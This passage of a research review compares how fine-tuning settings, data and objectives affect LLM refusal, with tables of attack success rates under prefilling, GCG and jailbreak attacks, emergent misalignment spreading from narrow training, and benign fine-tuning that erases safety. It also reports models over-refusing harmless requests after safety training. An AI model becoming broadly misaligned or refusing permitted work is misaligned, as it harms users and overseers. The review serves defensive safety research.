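| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 36.63% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 0.08% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 0.85% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 10.82% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 0.01% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 0.07% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 60.55% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| | Full | 0.00% | 0.02% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
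| | LoRA | 7.15% | 0.06% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Full fine-tuning had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) throughout, but this doesn't show that training in more directions makes refusal generalize better to unfamiliar jailbreaks, because the models also often refused harmless requests. Two of the three scored below 10% on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, where guessing would give 25%, and Mou and colleagues found the refusals when they read the answers.

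A rank of 8 was evidently enough to cover many kinds of jailbreak. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Mou and colleagues split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group at a time to the LoRA training. The ASR on SG-Bench fell from 36.63% to 25.03%, then to 5.06% and then to 1.69%. The single adapter in the table, trained on a sample from the same collection, had a slightly lower ASR of 0.85%. The gains across the three rounds therefore don't require more rank, and probably come from covering more kinds of attack.

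They also varied the rank directly and describe the effect as slight. Very large ranks weakened the safety gain, and very small ranks harmed general ability relatively more. The second finding contradicts Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, in which a lower rank should protect general ability as long as the adapter can still learn the task. The effect is small enough that the disagreement could come from the learning rate, since the best learning rate can change with rank.

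### The adapter's directions and the model's own

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage differently, by the direction of the update rather than its rank alone. They took the input directions to which the original weight matrix W₀ responds most strongly, and did the same for the change ΔW. For each matrix they compared the top eight from each:

similarity = largest entry of V_Δᵀ V₀

where the columns of V_Δ and V₀ are the two sets of directions. A value of zero means that the two sets are orthogonal, so an input along one of the original matrix's main directions would not activate the update. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

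LoRA did less damage even though it changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so a smaller update cannot explain the difference. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA shifted the hidden states less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. The orthogonality account fits this pattern, but it covers only the top eight of the thousands of input directions in each matrix, and the model's other skills could depend on the rest.

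A further test on Llama-3.1-8B used adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. In every case, the number of non-negligible singular values of ΔW equaled the rank, so training used all the available directions, even though fewer might have sufficed. This supports one premise of the regression theory, that training uses any excess rank, but using more directions did not produce a larger safety gain.

### Can a low-rank update change behavior broadly?

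A low-rank update can still affect many kinds of request. In experiments on emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter can produce this effect.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters on all the weight matrices that LoRA usually targets. Both setups led to harmful answers on eight harmless questions unrelated to the training examples.

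We cannot tell from these two setups which rank spreads the behavior further, because α and the learning rate also differed. The rank-1 adapter had α = 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002, while the rank-32 adapters had α = 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Under the usual scaling, which multiplies the adapter's output by α/r, the learning rate times α/r was 256 times larger for rank 1.

Emergent misalignment also doesn't measure refusal. Rao and colleagues tested the models on StrongREJECT and found no strong change, because the fine-tuning had mainly affected answers to harmless questions. The experiments are useful here only as evidence on how rank and training length affect generalization.

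### Higher rank reduced the spread in one model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested rank more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. They then sampled 800 answers to eight questions that did not mention code, and counted those that were both coherent and misaligned:

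| Training | Misaligned answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning on the same data gave only 0.3%. The middle column matters because models trained at higher ranks often answered in code, which could have hidden misalignment. The rate still fell among prose answers alone.

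Drake and Eberstadt explain this by an internal direction, already present in the original model, that is associated with misaligned behavior. Moving along it makes insecure code slightly more likely. A low-rank adapter has little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses the existing direction, which also affects unrelated answers. With more capacity, training can produce a narrow solution that doesn't rely on that direction.

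They tested this by pushing the model's activations along that direction and measuring how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction. The slope was −0.37 on secure code, so only part of the effect was specific to the flaws. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code had shrunk to about −0.004, so the shortcut no longer helped reduce the loss.

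The size of the update does not seem to explain why full fine-tuning had a narrow result. Broad misalignment stayed at or below 1.1% when a penalty for moving away from the original weights was added, even when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the model from learning insecure coding.

Update size could still explain part of the difference between the ranks. Drake and Eberstadt used a version of LoRA that divides α by the square root of the rank. If α stayed at 64, the factor multiplying BA fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, so the same changes in A and B would have produced much larger updates at low rank. The lower share of coherent answers at rank 1 is consistent with a more disruptive update.

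The pattern also did not appear in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, where broad misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment without any limit on rank, with full fine-tuning producing 22.1% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-weight model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give bad medical advice already brings a model close to general misalignment, whereas learning to write insecure code leaves it further away.

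Refusal data probably resemble the medical advice more than the code, because every training answer explicitly shows the behavior that could spread. If so, the model could learn to refuse broadly at any rank. If the shortcut explanation applies instead, a low rank might make refusal broader, provided the model already has a general refusal direction to reuse. Neither possibility suggests that a higher rank would make the model refuse a wider range of requests.

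### Why the general solution can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) proposed that training leads to broad misalignment because the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Soligo and colleagues' evidence as measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps its loss low when the weights shift slightly. "Give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice only about medicine", because the narrow rule has to include an exception for everything else. Narrow training data contain no examples of the exception, so learning it doesn't reduce the loss.

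The same reasoning applies to refusal. "Refuse" is a simpler rule than "refuse only if the request is harmful", and both fit training data that contain only harmful requests. This may be why the safety-only models in Mou and colleagues' experiment refused so many harmless requests after full fine-tuning. But the LoRA models largely avoided this problem, so a low rank does not always lead to the most general rule.

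The general solution does not spread evenly, either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA throughout to train models on harmful answers for one combination of topic and task, such as medical tutoring. The behavior spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic, so the spread depended strongly on the data even when the method stayed the same.

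### Learning rate and training length

Two experiments found little sign that a different learning rate or a longer run leads to a narrower solution. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several learning-rate schedules, including cosine decay and repeated rises and falls. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned on other questions. On 320 questions about harm, the largest such difference in alignment was 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

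Broad misalignment instead tracked the training loss, and higher loss correlated with better alignment on these questions (correlation of 0.84). The schedule affected misalignment mainly by changing how well the model learned the narrow data.

Drake and Eberstadt tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and one to three epochs in full fine-tuning on insecure code, where the solution was already narrow. At most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. Neither a higher rate nor more training made the behavior spread, so the settings did not change the type of solution here either.

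Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found that training length can matter when something blocks the general solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. They then identified 20 internal features that could cause or remove this behavior, and added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning pushed one of them in the harmful direction:

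total loss = training loss + λ · (sum of squared shifts in the harmful direction)

After one epoch, the misaligned share of answers fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested where the returning misalignment came from. The penalty acted on the output of layer 20, so training could have restored the misalignment through the later layers. But the misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they copied the original model's hidden state at layer 20 into the retrained model during generation. The harmful signal was therefore present at that layer, carried by features outside the 20 originally penalized. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment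 lower during long training.

The experiment shows that a result after one epoch may not hold after several. With more steps, the model found another way to reach the general solution, which still reduced the training loss. Without the penalty, the broad behavior had already appeared in the first epoch, so the experiment does not show that longer training makes an ordinary run more general. It does suggest a risk for developers who train only on harmful requests and add a penalty to prevent over-refusal. The penalty might work in a short run and fail in a longer one, because refusing everything would still reduce the loss on that data.

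## Do the training data and objective matter more than the settings?

Training data matter more than any tested setting for one kind of shallowness, a model's failure to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Changing the data at fixed settings cut these failures from 80.4% to 9.0%. For jailbreaks and later fine-tuning, changing the settings has sometimes had effects of comparable size. Most comparisons of data or objectives use the same learning rate for every method, which may favor some methods over others.

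### Recovery examples

Ordinary safety data contain no answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, because people rarely write such text and safety-trained models rarely produce it. Qi and colleagues therefore built these recovery examples artificially. Each one combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens, often in mid-sentence, and attached the refusal directly to the cut. The loss covers only the refusal:

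loss on one example = − log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

The harmful tokens serve as context, so training does not make the model more likely to write them. In half of the draws k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the model useful, Qi and colleagues added harmless requests with the model's own original answers:

L = 0.2 · (average loss on refusals) + 0.8 · (average loss on harmless answers)

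They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such triples for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, with 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch. That makes 160 steps and a ceiling of 0.0032 on the movement of any weight. This short run raised the per-token KL divergence from the base model at later positions of harmful answers, and made the model much more resistant to prefilling:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR before | ASR after |
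|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The benefit extended to attacks that do not write any of the model's answer. GCG searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to the request. With this attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. With an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful answer, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

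The "before" column describes the chat model without any further training, so differences from it could come from the new data, the 160 extra training steps, or both. Qi and colleagues also could not use recovery examples in the original safety training, because Meta has not released the data from that training.

### The same settings with different data

Lyu and colleagues ran the missing control in 2026, in the same experiment that produced the earlier results for 25-token openings. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 harmful requests in three ways. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00002, ten epochs, and batches of 16 safety and 16 harmless examples. The first run used ordinary refusals, and the second used recovery examples that began with exactly 50 harmful tokens. For the third, they placed the 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal and trained the model to refuse again from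 there.

| Training data | 50 tokens at the start | 100 tokens at the start | 50 tokens mid-answer | 100 tokens mid-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Harmful openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Harmful mid-answer passages | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

These percentages are not comparable with Qi and colleagues' figures, because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. A harmless but evasive continuation therefore also counts as a success. All the results in the table were scored the same way, and the gap of 71 percentage points in the first column is far too large to be noise. All three runs had the same limit on how far the weights could move.

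Training on openings also helped with mid-answer passages, but less, and it became less effective as the harmful text grew longer than the 50 tokens used in training. The model evidently learned something more general than stopping the harmful text after exactly 50 tokens, but its protection still depended on how closely the test resembled the training data.

### Why more steps on ordinary refusals are no substitute

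Unlikely tokens produce large gradients, and a refusal is very unlikely after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. A recovery example, in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal, therefore gives a strong training signal where the refusal begins, however late that is. An ordinary refusal gives almost no signal because the model has already learned it.

Training on ordinary refusals with a higher learning rate or for more epochs would move the weights further, but this would mainly make the model even more likely to refuse plain harmful requests. Any effect on what the model does partway through a harmful answer would be incidental.

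The same reasoning explains how Lyu and colleagues chose where to insert harmful passages. For each training example they tried 32 random positions in the refusal and scored each one:

score = (average log-probability of the harmful continuation) − (average log-probability of the likeliest refusal phrase)

The model then trained on the position with the highest score, where it was most likely to continue the harmful response. Refusal tokens tend to be unlikely there, so their gradients are large. As the model improves, the search can move to positions where the model still fails. Lyu and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen positions, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

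This training also protected newer models better against harmful passages placed mid-answer. With 50 harmful tokens mid-answer, the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% after training on openings. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, it was 2.1% compared with 17.0%. But the training protected Gemma less well against 50-token harmful openings, where the ASR was 18.1% instead of 13.5%.

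### Changing the objective instead of the examples

Targeted completion, the method that *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes, keeps harmful answers as training contexts but replaces the loss. At each position it finds the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model exceed those in the aligned model by the most. The new loss has two parts:

L = (KL divergence between the trained model and a "teacher") + a · (sum of the squared logits of those 100 tokens)

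The teacher's logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's logits minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. If the aligned model gives a refusal token a logit of 5 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher gives it 5.8.

The second part is meant to suppress the tokens that the base model favors, but squaring pulls a logit toward zero, so a favored token with a negative logit would become more likely, other things being equal. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the teacher, but the paper reports no run that uses the teacher alone.

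Bach and colleagues used 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, plus school mathematics to preserve general ability. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and an effective batch size of 32. The main text gives 20 epochs and the appendix 15. Human raters scored the answers to 384 AdvBench requests with prefilled openings:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
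| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

General ability barely changed. Bach and colleagues also tried recovery examples, but only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of requests, compared with 0.5% under the more complicated objective. With 384 requests, that is three harmful answers versus two, which is too small a difference to show that the more complicated objective works better. A difference would have been easier to detect on the other three models.

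### Supervised, reasoning-augmented and preference training

A broader comparison starts from base models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fully fine-tuned three of them in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised training. The second added written reasoning about whether a request is safe before each answer. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimization that needs no frozen copy of the model:

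L = (supervised loss on the preferred answer) − λ · log σ(Δ)

where Δ is larger the more likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. The tests were 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 prompts from StrongREJECT that mix plain requests with six kinds of disguise, and the harmless requests from XSTest.

| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
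|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
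| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate throughout, though it only barely beat reasoning on StrongREJECT for Qwen. Reasoning made little difference on WildJailbreak for Llama and Qwen, but it reduced over-refusal in all three models.

The training data differed in both comparisons, although Nguyen and colleagues describe these as differences between objectives with the data held fixed. Reasoning-augmented training uses the same supervised loss on different text. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set was different as well. The supervised runs used 16,000 harmless requests and 4,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions and answers. The ORPO runs used 11,179 examples from BeaverTails, apparently without the harmless requests.

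With a batch size of 128 and three epochs, the supervised runs took about 470 steps and the ORPO runs about 260. ORPO did better even though its fewer steps put a lower limit on how far the weights could move, which is evidence against larger updates as the reason for its advantage. A higher proportion of safety examples could still explain it.

Some of the apparent safety may also reflect lost ability, because a confused answer is less likely to count as harmful. On 200 general-knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 35.5% after supervised training and 28.5% after ORPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Small differences in over-refusal also mean little, because 7% of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same trained Gemma model.

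Nguyen and colleagues found that training changed how the network separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the separation peaked in the middle layers after supervised training and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. These results describe depth across layers, which need not correspond to depth across the tokens of an answer. The study did not measure token depth or test prefilling.

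*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, the safety gains from supervised training depended heavily on the dataset and often came with weaker reasoning. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. Again, it is hard to attribute this to the objective alone, because in reinforcement learning the model also trains on its own answers.

### The effect of the objective can depend on training length

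Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied later fine-tuning, where the aim is to learn a new task without losing safety. They compared six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity data:

- supervised fine-tuning
- DPO
- ORPO
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control marker such as "safe" before the request
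- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behavior in half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with being asked for it

Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the number of training tokens while keeping the LoRA rank at 16, the learning rate at 0.00002 and the batch size at 2 in all runs. With the batch size fixed, sixteen times the tokens meant roughly sixteen times the steps. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on school mathematics, the objectives gave similar attack success rates at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. The rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO had the steepest increases and ORPO had the lowest rate. The effect of the objective therefore depended on training length, and a comparison at a single length could have found either no effect or a large one.

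Some interaction between the KL penalty and the training settings follows from the mathematics. The divergence from the original model and its gradient are both zero at the start, so the penalty does not affect the first step. It becomes stronger only as the model moves away from the original.

The size of the interaction is less certain. On mathematics, the ASR averaged over training lengths and five kinds of jailbreak ranged from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest average, 8.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the description of it as consistently more vulnerable. On the other three datasets, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points.

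ORPO's advantage also has competing explanations. Its training data, like DPO's, included unsafe answers as rejected examples, which gave it safety information that the supervised runs lacked. It also learned the task more slowly. At 800,000 tokens, it had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. A model that has learned less of the new task may have stayed closer to its original behavior.

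### Did anyone tune the learning rate for each method?

None of these papers reports tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Lyu and colleagues used the same settings for all their datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings to match an earlier recipe, and Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately held settings constant. Bach and colleagues compared their method mainly with unmodified models.

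Comparing methods at the same settings favors whichever method happens to work well at those values. In the study that included the grid search on refusal data, the chosen learning rate was ten times higher once the data also included harmless requests. Comparing the two datasets at either rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

The supervised Llama model in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* may be an example of this. Training raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 59.6% but lowered its ASR on WildJailbreak by less than eight points. A different learning rate or number of epochs might have given a better balance, which would shrink ORPO's lead. The constants within an objective raise the same problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001, and the penalty's relatively high average ASR on mathematics may be due more to that value than to KL penalties in general.

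Tuning the settings is much less likely to overturn the result on recovery examples. To match it, some learning rate would have to make a model return to refusal after harmful openings without any training examples of doing so. A larger update might produce a little of this behavior by accident, but it would have to close a gap of 71 points.

### A setting and an objective tested together

Qi and colleagues provide a rare comparison in which a setting and an objective vary independently. It concerns later fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The setting was a warm-up, which raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The objective was a modified loss that limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer:

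L = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log-ratioₜ)

This loss multiplies the ordinary loss's gradient at each token by 2σ(−βₜ · log-ratioₜ), where log-ratioₜ is the log of token t's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning. The multiplier starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 after that. If a token's probability grows 2.7-fold, the multiplier falls to 0.24 with β = 2 but only to 0.95 with β = 0.1.

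| Later training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Modified loss | Modified loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Answers as an "obedient agent" | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |

In fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the warm-up produced nearly all of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), and the modified loss alone produced none. On harmful answers, the warm-up alone didn't help, but adding it to the modified loss cut the ASR from 29.1% to 4.6%. It probably helps there because the loss's multiplier starts at 1, which makes the first few steps almost the same as in ordinary training. At the full learning rate, those steps can damage refusal before the loss starts to restrain the updates.

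When the model was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, changing the data had about the same effect on the attack success rate (ASR) as the warm-up. A model first trained on recovery examples had an ASR of 2.1% after fine-tuning on the summaries with the ordinary loss and no warm-up.

### Which effects are larger?

The examples below come from different models and tests, so they can only be compared roughly. The learning-rate example is the earlier one from Li, Yu and colleagues, in which the higher-rate run also used twice as much data.

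| What changed | Test | ASR before | ASR after | Drop in points | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: recovery examples instead of ordinary refusals | 50 prefilled harmful tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% | 71.4 | 8.9 |
| Objective and data: ORPO instead of supervised training, Gemma | WildJailbreak | 44.2% | 3.4% | 40.8 | 13.0 |
| Objective: modified instead of ordinary loss in later fine-tuning, both with warm-up | HEx-PHI after harmful answers | 89.4% | 4.6% | 84.8 | 19.4 |
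| Settings and data: tenfold learning rate, twice the examples | Disguised requests, SALAD-Bench | 19.7% | 2.5% | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| Setting: ten warm-up steps in later fine-tuning, ordinary loss | HEx-PHI after dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Setting: ten warm-up steps in later fine-tuning, modified loss | HEx-PHI after "obedient agent" answers | 69.6% | 8.1% | 61.5 | 8.6 |

The two largest drops in the table, in percentage points, come from the modified loss and from recovery examples. One setting, the warm-up, came close, but only with the modified loss, where it lowered the ASR by 61.5 points, more than ORPO did. With the ordinary loss, it lowered the ASR by at most 34.7 points, on the "obedient agent" data. Measured as reduction factors, the rows that involve settings range from 6.2 to 8.6, close to the 8.9 for recovery examples but below both changes of objective. Not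 every setting matters this much. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA left refusal of plain harmful requests about equally strong.

The data most clearly matter more than the settings for token depth, where no experiment has found a comparable effect from the learning rate, batch size or number of steps. But the settings still have to let the model learn from the data. Qi and colleagues' 160 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 were enough for recovery examples to work. At 0.000001, the best rate in the grid search, the same run would have had a ceiling of only 0.00016 (160 steps times the learning rate), and the model might not have learned to recover at all.

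## Which settings of later fine-tuning erase safety?

When developers fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless data, a high learning rate weakens refusal most consistently. Small batches usually weaken it further, while extra epochs often have little additional effect. The choice of harmless examples can matter more than all three settings, and how far the weights move explains only part of the loss of refusal.

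### The first sweep

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. They first removed 1,902 safety-related examples, which left about 50,000. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to HEx-PHI from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Before this training, 0.3% of the answers were harmful.

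| Batch size | Steps (approximate) | Harmful answers, learning rate 0.00002 | Harmful answers, learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at every batch size. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 cut the share by about a third, and raising it to 128 did not reduce it further. Each run lasted one epoch, so smaller batches also meant more steps.

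Training for longer did little additional harm by itself. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, the share of harmful responses was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, where OpenAI let customers choose only the number of epochs, the share fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering harmful requests too, so the decline may not mean that they had regained their tendency to refuse.

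The learning rate may matter more than the number of epochs because much of the damage happens early, when Adam already takes full-sized steps. In the experiment on dialogue summaries, a ten-step warm-up prevented most of the rise in the attack success rate (ASR). A model that starts training at a high learning rate may lose much of its tendency to refuse in the first ten steps, leaving less for later epochs to damage.

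### How much can tuning alone achieve?

Kim and colleagues argue that poor settings cause most of the loss of safety, rather than harmless data as such. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 instructions and answers that Databricks employees wrote. They varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the batch size from 16 to 256, and gradient accumulation from 1 to 20 steps. They ran similar sweeps on a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, at learning rates of 0.000002 and below.

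A model can stay safe because it has learned very little. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the slower runs extra epochs and compared models of similar usefulness. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that a judge model grades out of ten. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced the attack success rate (ASR) at similar usefulness. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the ASR stayed high however long training lasted. Lowering the rate to 0.00002 reduced the ASR from 15.56% to 8.56%.

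The best settings they found for Llama-2-7B-Chat gave these results on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench:

| Later training data | ASR, default settings | ASR, best settings | MT-Bench, default settings | MT-Bench, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 4.46 | 4.89 |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 4.98 | 4.67 |
| Answers as an "obedient agent" | 45.77% | 0.0% | 3.03 | 3.03 |

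After fine-tuning on Dolly, better settings also cut the ASR from 63.46% to 13.27% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a Microsoft Phi-3 model of similar size. On the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, they lowered the Llama model's ASR only from 57.5% to 48.85%, and its score on the harmless prompts in the same collection fell from 80.48% to 74.76%.

Kim and colleagues' default settings make hyperparameter tuning look more effective than it is. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch of 8 on each of two devices. Qi and colleagues had used the same learning rate on Alpaca with the officially recommended batch of 128. They measured an ASR of 5.2% on the same 520 requests, lower than the 8.08% Kim and colleagues reached on Alpaca with their best settings. Both groups measured ASR by searching for refusal phrases, though their phrase lists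 and prompts may have differed. Much of the improvement Kim and colleagues found probably comes from correcting an unusually small batch.

Two of the three main sweeps also vary the same quantity, effective batch size, because gradient accumulation is another way of increasing it. Larger batches meant fewer training steps, even with extra epochs. One epoch on Dolly takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 but 57 at 256, and five epochs at 256 take only 285.

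A more basic problem with MT-Bench is that it does not test whether a model has learned anything from Dolly. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured MT-Bench scores of 5.40 for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after training on Dolly. Because fine-tuning lowered the score, a model that had hardly changed would do well on both safety and MT-Bench. A fairer comparison would use runs that perform equally well on held-out examples from the new task.

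### Is LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

LoRA damaged safety less than full fine-tuning in one study and seemed to damage it more in another. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.72% after LoRA training on Dolly, compared with 15.96% after full fine-tuning at the default settings. Qi and colleagues found 25.2% harmful answers after LoRA training on Alpaca, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning.

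Most of the difference Qi and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears at equal batch sizes. Their LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, while the full fine-tuning run used 128 and 0.00002. Full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, close to the LoRA figure. Training fewer parameters apparently isn't enough to protect refusal when the learning rate is higher.

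The constant that scales the adapter matters too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small models for one epoch on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. They then counted how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench. In three of the models they compared α/r factors of 2 and 8 at the same learning rate. These are the results for requests in English:

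| Model | Before training | Language of the training data | Factor 2 | Factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | English | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| | | Portuguese | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| | | Hindi | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | English | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| | | Portuguese | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| | | Hindi | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | English | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| | | Portuguese | 68.6% | 72.5% |
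| | | Hindi | 46.0% | 36.5% |

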